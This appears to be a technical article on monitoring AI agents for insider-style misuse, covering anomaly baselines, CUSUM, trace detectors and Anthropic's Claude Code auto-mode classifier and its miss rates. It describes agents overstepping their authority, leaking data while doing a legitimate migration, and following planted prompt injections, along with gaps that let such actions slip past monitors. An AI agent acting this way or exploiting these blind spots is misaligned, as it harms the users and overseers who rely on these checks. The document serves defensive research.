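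The general detector learns to tell real user-days from fake ones. It makes the fakes by choosing each feature's value separately, so the values don't go together as they do in real work. A real day that resembles the fakes has an unusual combination of values, even if each value is ordinary. These combinations mattered, because the AUC in September fell from 0.970 to 0.793 when the researchers removed 29 features that varied little and so looked weak.

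The detector for a leader with accomplices looks for one kind of theft, and the planted scenario happened to resemble it. Even so, the detector gave no score to 33 of September's 98 planted user-days, because they did not fit its description. Later work on PRODIGAL therefore combined many detectors. Young, Memory and colleagues report in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* that the combination found a large variety of scenarios its developers had not anticipated. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* reports that over 16 months of data the combination came within 5% of the best individual detectors, which the researchers could identify only afterwards.

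The choice of baseline also affected the results. In September, when the general detector compared each day with the same person's other days, it put 72 planted user-days in its top 5,000 but only 3 in its top 500. When it compared each day with everyone else's activity on that date, it put 57 in the top 5,000 and 20 in the top 500. A company that can review only a few hundred alerts might prefer the comparison with everyone else, even though its AUC was lower, at 0.863.

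Neither baseline includes the reason for a change. Senator and colleagues write that telling insider threats from legitimate work often requires personnel records, organization charts, project assignments and working hours. They hoped to use more such sources later, partly so the system could explain its alerts to analysts.

### Searching for a reason

A doctor who is locked out of a record may be unable to treat the patient, so hospitals usually let many employees open records, and they log each access. In *Explanation-Based Auditing*, Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) proposed searching the hospital's other data for a reason for each access, rather than searching the log for unusual behavior. Accesses for which no reason was found would be treated as potentially suspicious.

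A reason has to connect the patient to the employee who opened the record. In one example, Dr. Dave opens Alice's record. The system finds her appointment with him in the appointments table and can show it to her as the reason. Nurse Nick also opens the record, but he isn't listed on the appointment. He and Dr. Dave regularly open the same patients' records, so the system puts them in the same working group and explains Nick's access through Dr. Dave's appointment.

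Suppose that Dr. Evan, an invented dermatologist, opens Alice's record that evening. Alice had an appointment that day, but this doesn't explain why Dr. Evan in particular looked. If the system finds no referral, test order or shared group linking the appointment to him, the access stays unexplained and somebody may need to review it. Dr. Evan may have been snooping, or Dr. Dave may have phoned him for advice without recording the call.

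Fabbri and LeFevre tested the method on a week of records from the University of Michigan Health System, covering about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 employees. Four simple reasons explained 90% of the accesses: an appointment, a visit or a document linking the patient to the employee, or an earlier access by the same employee. Adding working groups raised the share above 94%.

Most of the 90% came from repeat accesses. When an employee opened a particular record for the first time, appointments, visits and documents explained the access in only about 11% of cases, mainly because those tables list the doctor but not the nurses. Adding working groups and records of laboratory tests, medication and radiology raised that share to about 73% on the last day of the week.

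If Dr. Evan's first access to Alice's record was improper, the repeat rule still counts it as the reason for every later access. A reviewer who misses the first one will therefore never see the rest.

Extra data can also produce false reasons for an access. Fabbri and LeFevre tested this by mixing the real log with an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. When the system used only appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the accesses it explained through broad working groups were real. Adding laboratory, medication and radiology records lowered that figure to 66%. Real snooping may be harder to catch than these random pairs, because a nurse who is curious about a patient on the nurse's own ward already has a plausible connection to the record.

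Even if the method explains 94% of 4.5 million weekly accesses, about 270,000 a week are left to review. Fabbri later helped turn it into a product that also ranks accesses by suspiciousness. A presentation at an Internet2 workshop, *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), advertised that the product could filter out 95–99% of accesses. At Michigan, filtering out 99% would still leave about 45,000 a week. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) lists human effort among the obstacles to insider-threat detection and suggests that AI agents could help with this and other labor-intensive security work.

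Many unexplained accesses came from staff who work across the hospital. Accesses by nurses who help other departments with intravenous lines were among the hardest to explain, because the data did not record why each nurse had treated a patient. Accesses by radiologists and pharmacists had also been hard to explain, because the system couldn't search the tables of requests for their services until the researchers obtained them.

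Frequent changes of duty also complicated the study. Michigan's compliance office told Fabbri and LeFevre that residents and medical students may change departments as often as once a week. In the sample week, some medical students appeared in the psychiatric group because they were working in psychiatry. A permanent group for all medical students would have been wrong, so the system needs to relearn its groups regularly. On the test data, working groups learned from the log did better than official department codes, partly because people from different departments often work together.

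A hospital that knows too little about its staff's routines can end up treating most of their access to records as suspicious. *Illegitimate HIS Access by Healthcare Professionals Detection System* describes a nine-day test in July 2019 in which a set of rules classed 79% of record reads as suspicious. The paper lists a lack of detailed information about professionals' routines as a limitation.

### Resignations, role changes and tickets

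Working insider-threat programs add personnel data to the logs, using some of it to explain unusual activity and some to flag people as higher risk.

A role change can explain an employee's activity or raise doubts about it. If an accountant moves to the payroll team, a sudden interest in salary files makes sense, but continued access to the old team's files may not. Tickets mostly help explain activity. Systems that protect administrator accounts can require a valid ticket number before releasing a password, although the ticket doesn't prove that the administrator did only the work it described.

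Insider-threat programs mostly treat a resignation as a reason for suspicion. The CERT Division has long advised companies to monitor employees' activity in the weeks around their departure, because many of the intellectual property thefts in its case files happened then. Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management can import resignation dates, job-level changes and performance reviews from a personnel system, and can start scoring an employee's activity when the resignation date arrives. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends a threat management team drawn from several disciplines, including human resources, so that technical staff don't have to interpret such information alone.

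Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, 200 of whom have resigned and are about to leave. This month ten employees steal data, and five of them are leavers. The theft rate is then 2.5% among leavers and about 0.05% among everyone else. Leavers are much more likely to steal data, but 195 of the 200 did not, and half the thieves have not resigned.

The figures behind such a calculation may be biased. If investigators check every leaver's laptop and almost nobody else's, most of the thieves they catch will be leavers, and the company may give resignation more weight as a result. Performance reviews and disciplinary records also depend on managers, so an unfair manager can raise an employee's risk score. Neither ELICIT nor PRODIGAL tested the same detectors with and without personnel records, so neither shows how much these records improve precision or add bias.

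Hospitals provide some evidence on the precision of rules for flagging suspicious access. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that links personnel data to the access log to find employees who open the records of co-workers, relatives, neighbors or prominent people. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) examined rules of this kind on a week of data with 8 million accesses. Some flags appeared more often than the researchers expected. Hospital employees sometimes treat their co-workers, and five simple clinical reasons explained 16–43% of the flagged accesses. The researchers present these shares as a minimum, and a flagged access without a simple reason may still be innocent, so the rules' precision could be much lower than the figures suggest.

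### High scores on synthetic data

Companies rarely publish records of their employees' behavior, so many researchers use a synthetic dataset from the CERT Division. It imitates an organization's logs over 17 months and includes simulated malicious insiders. One widely used release has 1,000 benign users and 70 malicious ones, while another has 3,995 benign users and five malicious ones.

Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025), in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, trained a neural network on sequences of benign activity and flagged users whose activity the network reconstructed poorly. On a test set of 30 benign and 70 malicious users, the system caught all the malicious users with a precision of 99%. On another set of 120 benign and five malicious users, it again caught all five, but its best precision was 42%.

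Most of the fall in precision between the two tests came from the smaller share of malicious users in the second. The detector itself did not get much worse. It wrongly flagged one of the 30 benign users in the first set and seven of the 120 in the second, so its false positive rate rose from 3.3% to 5.8%. If it flagged 5.8% of all 3,995 benign users in that release, it would raise about 233 false alarms for five real cases, a precision of about 2%. The paper's headline accuracy of 96.6% comes from a combined test set in which 45% of the users were malicious.

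A more realistic mix of users would fix only part of the problem, because a simulation includes only the behavior its designers thought of, and real logs are messier. *Developing Visualisations to Enhance an Insider Threat Product* (Graham, Kukla and colleagues, 2021) examines nearly 900,000 alerts from a company with more than 15,000 users. One week produced 140,000 alerts, which an analyst attributed to problems setting up the alert rules or introducing a new one. One account that did not belong to a real person set off more than 100,000 alerts by repeating the same action. Some alerts contained more than a thousand events each because the software kept recording new events while somebody watched a long video.

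After the researchers removed the worst of these problems, over 13,500 users, roughly nine in ten, had still set off at least one alert in 27 months. A past alert is therefore very weak evidence that an employee is dangerous. A detector trained only on simulated office work could easily mistake a faulty rule or a long video for an attack.

ELICIT and PRODIGAL avoided much of this by planting artificial misuse in real activity, which makes their false alarm figures more believable. Their detection rates still depend on how well the red teams imitated thieves. ELICIT's attackers also had to keep malicious work separate from their normal work so that the researchers could remove it later, but real insiders can mix the two, as the agent does in version D.

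### From employees to agents

Agents don't resign, get into debt or resent being passed over for promotion, so an operator can't look for these warning signs. The nearest equivalents are probably events that can change an agent's behavior, such as a model update or reading an untrusted web page. Like a resignation, these events may justify a closer look, but most will be harmless.

The operator can have much better records than ELICIT did, though. In ELICIT's data, 83% of events did not initially identify the user, so the researchers had to infer the user from nearby events. They still could not attribute about 29% of all events. An operator can attach the agent's identity, session and ticket number to every tool call. This doesn't happen automatically, and an agent that uses an employee's login may look like the employee in the logs.

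Recorded instructions also make explanation-based auditing easier. Fabbri and LeFevre had to guess from appointments why a doctor might need a record, because they decided that entering a reason each time would be too much work for doctors. An agent can include a ticket number with every call with almost no extra work. For the migration in version A, the system could look up each customer on the ticket's list and find a reason for every read. In version C there is no ticket, so the 12,000 reads would have no such explanation.

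The method would miss some misbehavior. In version B, the agent has a good reason to read each of its 40 records, and a rule that accepts repeat accesses would also accept the next 300 reads of each one. In version D, the system would find the leak only if it required a reason for each place the agent sent data as well as for each read.

An agent's role may explain its access to records less well than an employee's does. The administrative staff in ELICIT and the intravenous nurses in Michigan attracted suspicion because they worked for many departments, and a company may use a single agent in the same way. If the agent handles refunds in the morning and a database migration at night, its role gives little idea of which records it should be reading at a given time.

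## Building a baseline that depends on the task

An agent that does several kinds of work needs a separate description of normal activity for each. Building one requires records of which job each tool call belonged to, which ordinary logs may not include. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026) describes this problem at Salesforce, whose customers build their own agents on its platform. The early engineering logs recorded what happened but didn't link the user who started an agent to the agent that acted. Without that link, the security team couldn't tell a heavy user from a compromised agent.

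### What to record

*Agent Behavior Analytics*, from the security vendor Exabeam, points out that an agent using borrowed credentials may never appear in the logs under its own name. Giving every agent its own identity solves this but doesn't show why the agent acted.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, lists its fields for generative AI in *Gen AI*. The table compares those fields with what an operator would want to know about the support agent's 12,000 reads.

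| What to record | What it shows about the 12,000 reads | OpenTelemetry's generative AI fields |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent made them | Agent identifier and name |
| Requester | Who asked for the work | None |
| Task identifier | Which ticket they belong to | Conversation identifier and workflow name, but no ticket |
| Parent agent | Whether another agent delegated the job | None, though OpenTelemetry can link an operation to the one that started it |
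| Tool arguments | Which customers the agent looked up | Tool arguments |
| Data touched | Whether the reads covered 12,000 customers or 40 | Data source and tool results |
| Destination | Where the agent sent copies | None, but the address may appear in the tool arguments |
| Versions | Whether an update came just before the burst | Agent version, model name and tool definitions |

Operators can add their own fields for the requester and ticket, and may have to switch on some of the standard ones. For a call that starts an agent, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* always requires only the type of operation and the model's provider. It includes the agent's identifier and version when they are available, and makes the messages sent to the model optional because they may contain personal data. The conventions are also unfinished. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry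 GenAI Conventions* (2026), they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by August 21.

Uber keeps a fuller record. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program on employees' computers that reads the local files of coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code once an hour. It reconstructs each session, including the user's prompt, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. If a user asked for a ticket summary and the agent read login keys and then contacted a website, one record would contain both the request and the actions. Intercepting traffic at a network gateway would be easier to build but would capture less of this context. The record is sensitive, so Uber removes secrets where it can and lets only security staff read the rest.

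If the agent fills in the ticket number itself, a hijacked agent can attach the number of any open ticket to its calls. The system that assigns the work should therefore add the number before the agent starts, and the agent should have no way to change it.

### How rare for this task

With these records, the operator can judge how rare an amount of activity is for the task at hand, rather than how rare it is overall. *Conditional Anomaly Detection* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2007) sets out the general method, which divides the data into result attributes, which can reveal an anomaly, and environmental attributes, which are not signs of an anomaly in themselves but change which results are normal. *Explainable Contextual Anomaly Detection* illustrates this with height and weight. A person far from the average on both may have a normal weight for their height.

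Write Y for the measured activity, such as the number of reads in a session, and y for the value in the session under review. An ordinary baseline flags the session when

P(Y ≥ y) < α

where α is a small threshold such as 0.001. A context-conditioned baseline flags it when

P(Y ≥ y | X = x) < α

where x is the context, such as the task type, the requester's role and the number of customers on the ticket. An operator who also worries about too little activity can test the lower tail in the same way.

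Suppose the support agent's daily reads have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15. In version A, the agent makes 12,000 reads, which is (12,000 − 40) / 15, or about 800 standard deviations above the mean. But the migration ticket covers 12,400 customers, so the agent made 97% of the reads expected at one per customer. If earlier migrations averaged 100% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, this one is 0.8 standard deviations below average and raises no alarm. Versions B and C have no migration ticket, so the operator compares them with ordinary support work, and both remain about 800 standard deviations above the mean.

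Version D has the same ticket and the same number of reads as version A, so it passes too. To catch it, the operator has to measure other results, such as how many records the agent sends outside the company during a migration. If that number has always been zero, sending 300 records is very unusual.

Standard deviations are a rough guide here, because activity counts tend to have a long upper tail. The operator can use ranks instead. If the agent has done 20 migrations and the new one is larger relative to its ticket than any of them, the estimated tail probability is 1 in 21, or about 5%. With 20 examples the estimate can't go lower, however extreme the new migration is. A threshold of 0.001 needs at least 1,000 past examples of the same kind of work, which few operators will have for migrations. The rest have to accept a looser threshold or assume a shape for the tail.

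Even with a perfect model of normal activity, an α of 0.001 flags about 100 of every 100,000 legitimate sessions, and more if the operator tests several results separately.

### Choosing the context

Adding context makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer examples to compare with. Twenty task types, five requester roles, four times of day and three software versions make 1,200 combinations. An operator with 6,000 past sessions would average five per combination, and many combinations would have none. Modeling a relationship, such as reads per customer on the ticket, is often better than keeping a separate baseline for every size of job.

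Some context can hide misbehavior. If the operator takes the task type from the agent's own description of its work, a hijacked agent that calls its data theft a backup will be compared with real backups. Session length is risky for a similar reason, because a leak can lengthen the session, which then makes a large number of reads look normal. The safest context comes from systems the agent can't write to, such as the ticket system and the record of software updates.

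Time of day could go on either side of Song and colleagues' division between context and result. An operator who treats it as context compares night work with other night work, while one who treats it as a result considers night work itself a little suspicious. The first choice seems better for an agent that runs scheduled jobs, and the second for an agent that only answers customers in office hours, since it has little reason to be active at 3 a.m.

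An attribute can also measure something other than what its designers intended. Rittinghouse and Huang's team at Salesforce built a score for the complexity of database queries, expecting thieves to write complicated ones. But agents write the queries on Salesforce's platform, so the score mostly reflected the agent's design. The team dropped the score and got better results from simple counts, such as how often an agent ran a tool or touched sensitive data.

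### When there are few examples

A new agent has no history. Salesforce expects noisy alerts for about an agent's first 14 days, while AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data before relying on a baseline. Waiting that long is impossible for an agent that a company creates for one job and deletes an hour later. For such agents, the operator has to build a baseline for each kind of job and apply it to every new agent that does that job.

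An agent with a short history can borrow from similar agents, much as peer group analysis does with bank accounts. A simple way is to take a weighted average:

estimate = (n × own average + k × group average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of the agent's own examples, and k controls how many of them it takes to outweigh the group. Suppose an agent has done three migrations and averaged 1.4 reads per customer, while similar agents average 1.0. With k set to 10, its estimate is (3 × 1.4 + 10 × 1.0) / 13, or about 1.09. After 90 migrations at the same rate, the estimate would be 1.36, close to the agent's own average.

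A borrowed baseline seems to work across tasks but much less well across tools. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic traces in which some agents follow injected instructions. Testing the detectors on unfamiliar tasks made no clear difference, since those tasks used the same tools as the training data. But when the researchers hid the tools' names during testing, as if every tool were new, the false positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for a simple classifier and from 4.5% to 74% for a model that reads the sequence of calls.

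Part of the cause was that the sequence model's code for "unknown tool" never appeared in the training traces, so the model had not learned how to handle it. When the researchers randomly replaced some tool names with that code during training, the false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. An operator who plans to replace or rename tools could do the same.

Borrowing from another organization looks much worse. Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, a different benchmark, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. The best of them mostly recognized the fixed wording of the benchmark's attacks, so its AUC of 0.996 is little evidence of how well it would do in a company.

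### Updating without learning the wrong thing

An agent's normal activity changes over time, so a fixed baseline will eventually flag every day as anomalous. AWS advises operators to recalculate the baseline over a moving window, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It also recommends displaying anomalies alongside software updates, so that staff can see whether a change in behavior followed an update to the agent.

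For a planned update, the operator can often predict what should change. If a database tool will return fewer records per call, the number of calls should rise, while the number of distinct records and the list of destinations should stay the same. The operator can check this before release by running the new version on a fixed set of old tasks in a test environment, then adjust only the baseline for calls. If the operator instead reset every baseline and relearned it over two weeks, a leak that began on the day of the update could become part of the new baseline.

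A baseline built from a moving window can also come to count misbehavior as normal without any update. Suppose a compromised agent reads 40 records a day and increases this by 2% a week. After a year it reads about 112 a day, but each week's total is only slightly higher than the last. Security researchers call this poisoning when an attacker causes it, but an agent that slowly picks up a bad habit has the same effect on the baseline.

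One defense is to keep a fixed reference and add up small departures from it. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which factories have long used to monitor production, does this:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + y_t − μ − k)

Each day, the rule subtracts the reference mean μ and an allowance k from activity y_t and adds the result to a running sum. The sum falls when activity is below μ + k, though never below zero, and the rule raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit h. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and five standard deviations for h. The support agent has a mean of 40 reads a day and a standard deviation of 15, so k is 7.5, h is 75, and the rule adds the number of reads minus 47.5 each day.

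Suppose the agent starts to leak about 15 extra records a day:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | 58 | 49 | 61 | 44 | 66 | 57 | 52 | 63 | 55 |
| Cumulative sum | 10.5 | 12.0 | 25.5 | 22.0 | 40.5 | 50.0 | 54.5 | 70.0 | 77.5 |

The CUSUM alarm sounds on day 9. No single day reaches 85 reads, three standard deviations above the mean, so an ordinary alarm set at that level would not sound. If the daily counts are independent and normally distributed, CUSUM takes about 10 days on average to catch this leak, and the ordinary alarm takes about 44. Their false alarm rates are similar, at roughly one in 940 days for CUSUM and one in 740 days for the ordinary alarm.

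CUSUM also has to account for context. On raw counts, the migration in version A would push the sum to nearly 12,000, and a typical day afterwards would lower it by only 7.5. The operator should therefore sum the differences between actual reads and the number expected for each task. The reference mean also has to stay fixed until someone has explained a change. If it follows the moving window, it will climb toward 55 in the example and the sum will stop growing.

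The alarm doesn't show whether the increase is a leak. Fifteen extra reads a day could also come from a growing number of customers, in which case the operator should approve a new reference.

### Tests on agent traces

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) provides some evidence that knowing the task helps. Advani took lists of steps that agents had planned or carried out and had GPT-5 insert one to three bad steps into some of them. In one example, the task was to change a family's phone services, and the added steps included searching for new apps to download.

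The study scores detectors by F1, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of bad cases that the detector catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Three standard anomaly detectors that ignored the task scored 0.69, 0.55 and 0.53. These results are very weak, because the test contained 836 bad lists and 1,000 good ones, and a detector that flagged every list would score about 0.63. Advani explains that these detectors averaged the steps together, which hides one bad step among many good ones.

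Trajectory Guard processes the steps in order and learns to match each task with its own steps rather than those of other tasks. It also learns to compress a list of steps and rebuild it, on the theory that badly ordered or malformed lists are harder to rebuild. On a separate validation set, matching alone scored 0.82, rebuilding alone scored 0.75, and the two together scored 0.92.

The rise from 0.75 to 0.92 is probably the best estimate of what the task adds, because both models learned the order of the steps and Advani tested them on the same data. The larger gap between 0.69 and 0.92 also reflects the weakness of the standard detectors and a different set of examples.

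The inserted steps limit what these scores mean. A model trained to spot steps that don't fit may be good at finding the ones GPT-5 writes on request, and some of those are odd but harmless, such as checking the tower maintenance schedule during a phone upgrade. Trajectory Guard also caught 86% of 3,802 bad traces from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 recorded failures, but those sets contained no good traces, so these results don't measure false alarms. F1 also fell from 0.96 on lists of two to five steps to 0.87 on lists of 11 or more, and it may be even lower on a migration with at least 12,000 calls.

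*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) learns rules from an agent's past traces. One of its test agents directs patients to hospital departments. The agent calls two tools to analyze the patient's symptoms, then fetches a checklist from each relevant department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it may fetch either the orthopedic or the psychiatric checklist first, and both orders are normal.

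TraceAegis infers from past traces that the department tools are interchangeable, and splits each trace into short units, such as the symptom tools followed by the orthopedic checklist. A language model summarizes the conditions in which each unit occurred, such as knee or arm pain for patients sent to orthopedics. TraceAegis flags a new trace if it contains a unit that never occurred before or a familiar unit in the wrong conditions, such as a patient with foot pain being sent to the ear, nose and throat department.

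The researchers tested this on the hospital agent and a purchasing agent. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis scored an F1 of 0.965 for the hospital and 0.932 for purchasing, while DeepSeek-V3 without the learned rules scored 0.850 and 0.842. About half the test traces were abnormal, so the results imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3% of normal hospital traces and 7% of normal purchasing traces. Its scores depended a good deal on the language model, falling to 0.814 and 0.739 with the smaller Gemma-3-27B.

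Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, where a red team interfered with an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 attacks that changed the order or content of the agent's steps. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished testing the code. This agent always follows the same five stages, so a change of order stands out. A general-purpose agent has no such routine. Liu and colleagues don't give a false alarm rate for the company test.

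The benchmark's abnormal traces are either new and malicious or familiar in form but wrong in content. The benchmark has no category for work that is new and legitimate, like the migration in version A. By design, TraceAegis would flag the first migration if it used tools in a combination the agent had never used before. New traces can also add relationships between tools to the rules but never remove old ones. If one bad trace gets into the training data, the relationships it adds stay until somebody rebuilds the rules without that trace.

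Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of trace detectors, including both of these. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, between 16% and 86% of cases were bad, and no study varied that share. Their own simple classifier had a respectable AUC of 0.879, but they calculated that if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. The mix of legitimate sessions mattered almost as much. Precision was 11.7% against ordinary sessions alone and 3.9% against harmless sessions chosen to be difficult.

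### Baselines in use at Salesforce and Uber

Salesforce runs the largest published example of baselines for deployed agents, covering more than 12,000 active agents a day in 55,000 customer organizations. Its system compares each session with baselines for the user, the agent and the organization. It measures things like the number of database calls, what share of all the data the session accessed, and whether the agent touched fields it rarely uses. It doesn't read the prompts, for privacy reasons. It produces fewer than 30 alerts from about 1.8 million prompts a day, with a delay of 12 to 24 hours.

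Rittinghouse and Huang found that the agent's baseline gave far fewer false alarms than the user's, because an agent's logic is more constrained than a person's behavior. This is encouraging for agents with narrow jobs. But the team tunes the system toward the number of alerts it wants, so the figure of 30 alerts a day is partly a choice. Any detector can produce few alerts if its threshold is high enough. The talk gives no miss rate, and the team was still building a process to record which alerts were correct.

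Combining three baselines should reduce chance alarms, because a random fluctuation is unlikely to affect all three at once. But a single large new job could affect all three. The migration in version A would be unusual for the agent, probably for the employee who requested it, and perhaps for the whole company, all for the same reason. The three deviations would seem like separate evidence, much as ELICIT counted an assistant's varied duties separately. Because the system can't read the prompts, it can't tell that the migration was the task.

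Uber's system, ADR, uses one language model to screen every session and another to investigate the suspicious ones, drawing on company policies and the source code of the tools. On the researchers' own benchmark, it caught 28 of 42 attacks and flagged none of 260 harmless tasks. In daily use, analysts judged 49% of its alerts false, 34% genuine problems, and 17% real attack behavior by people with permission, mostly Uber's own security testers. Many of the false alarms came from big, complicated sessions, such as the analysis of a large codebase.

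So a detector that sees the request can still misjudge large jobs. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), language models that searched system logs for attacks had a similar problem. They flagged a lot of harmless activity, and their explanations suggested that they were very sensitive to high volume. Still, about half of Uber's alerts pointed to something real, compared with 0.25% for a volume alarm in the invented example of 100,000 sessions. The comparison is loose because many of Uber's genuine cases were exposed passwords and keys, which are probably much more common than thefts by agents.

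### New is not the same as forbidden

All these methods have trouble with a task that nobody has given the agent before. Suppose version A is the company's first migration, so there are no earlier migrations from which to estimate the distribution of Y given x. If the operator flags every new kind of task, every legitimate new job will raise an alert. The operator could use data from similar work, such as data exports, but an export may be a poor guide to a migration. The 97% figure doesn't require earlier migrations because its expected number came from the ticket, but that makes it no more reliable than the ticket.

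Behavior can't show whether an agent's work is permitted when permitted and forbidden work look the same. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, demonstrates this with a harmless program that imitates an agent. The program and the agent run the same script in the same way and differ only in the remote service they contact, so a rule that ignores the service has to flag both or neither. The paper concludes that whether a tool is authorized depends on identity and policy, and can't be determined from its behavior.

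Many systems deal with missing history by flagging anything that happens for the first time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes one such system, which records where each identity normally sends data and treats any new destination as a departure from that pattern. In version D, the agent has never sent anything to the new customer system or to the outside address, so this test would flag both the migration and the leak.

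## Checking actions against what was asked

Comparing each copy's destination with the ticket would expose the leak in version D, even if the agent had never done a migration before. This kind of check needs no record of the agent's past activity, but it needs a clear statement of what the agent may do, and many requests don't contain one.

### From a request to a scope

Declared intent includes requests, tickets and signed instructions, and it can also include standing rules, such as a company policy against emailing customer data. It must come from someone with authority over the work. Text the agent finds on a web page or in a customer's comment never counts as declared intent, and neither does the agent's own account of what the user wanted.

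To check a tool call, the operator has to turn the declared intent into an authorization scope. For the migration, the scope might look like this:

| Part of the scope | What the ticket permits | A call outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Reading records and copying them | Deleting the old records |
| Targets | The 12,400 customers on the list | Reading the record of a customer not on the list |
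| Destination | The new customer system | Copying a record to an outside address |
| Period | Until the migration is finished | Reading the records again a month later |

Deleting the old records would be unauthorized because the ticket doesn't ask for it, even though it might serve the goal of the migration, since the company may not want two copies. The agent that deleted shared branches after a request to "clean up old branches" went wrong in the same way, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another incident Anthropic describes, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

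Limiting the scope to the literal words of a request doesn't work either. Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug expects it to read the code and run the tests without asking about each step. The hard cases are steps the user neither mentioned nor obviously expected.

### How Anthropic's classifier decides

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, a second language model makes many of these decisions. Every proposed action falls into one of three tiers:

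1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has already allowed in the settings, although auto mode ignores settings broad enough to permit almost any command.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because version control software lets the user review them.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the creation of subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the work.

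A coding agent could therefore read 12,000 local files without triggering a check until it tried to send them somewhere. That seems reasonable for source code, but a hospital whose agents read medical records would probably want to check the reads too.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage receives the same information and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely necessary.

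Both stages have to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a program and runs it, for example, the classifier has to evaluate what the program does. The classifier compares the action with more than twenty rules against things like destroying data, disabling logs and skipping reviews, then looks for exceptions, then checks what the user authorized. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" is treated as a question, so it doesn't authorize a fix.

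The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages because the agent could argue that a risky action is safe, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It removes the results of tool calls because attackers can plant instructions there. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the agent's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it can still block the transfer because the user didn't ask for it. But without tool results, if the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

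Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overreach. With only the tool calls, and not the user's messages, it missed less overreach than any other version, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The version given only tool calls had the same weakness as the volume alarm. It could flag a branch deletion as dangerous, but a deletion the user asked for and one the agent started unprompted can be the same command. A checker that can't read the request has to block both or allow both. Blocking both keeps the miss rate low, so a low miss rate doesn't show that a detector can tell new work from misbehavior. Anthropic doesn't give figures for this version, so it isn't clear how many requested actions it blocked.

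### Error rates and the typical miss

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate on 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Miss rate on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first stage blocked. It can clear false alarms, but it can't catch anything the first stage let through, so adding it can only lower the false positive rate and raise the miss rate.

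The trade-off looks worthwhile. The first stage alone is about 11 times as likely to block an overreaching call as a legitimate one (93.4% versus 8.5%). The two stages together are about 200 times as likely. If one call in 1,000 were overreach, about 1% of the first stage's blocks would be correct, compared with 17% for the two stages together. These figures are rough, partly because 52 cases is a small sample.

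Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the classifier would wrongly block about 48 of the 12,000 calls in version A's migration if it checked each one separately. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the migration would stop partway. But the calls in a migration are so alike that the classifier might well accept nearly all of them or block nearly all.

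In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. The classifier found a related request but didn't check whether it covered the action's full effect. Sometimes it treated the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one. The reviewer who closes the alert in version D after finding a genuine ticket makes the same mistake. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

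Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes several changes the company had made by August 2026. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine in one place and a leak in another. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives a list of what the user has changed. It is also supposed to block data exfiltration even if the user asks for it, so a user who wants such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

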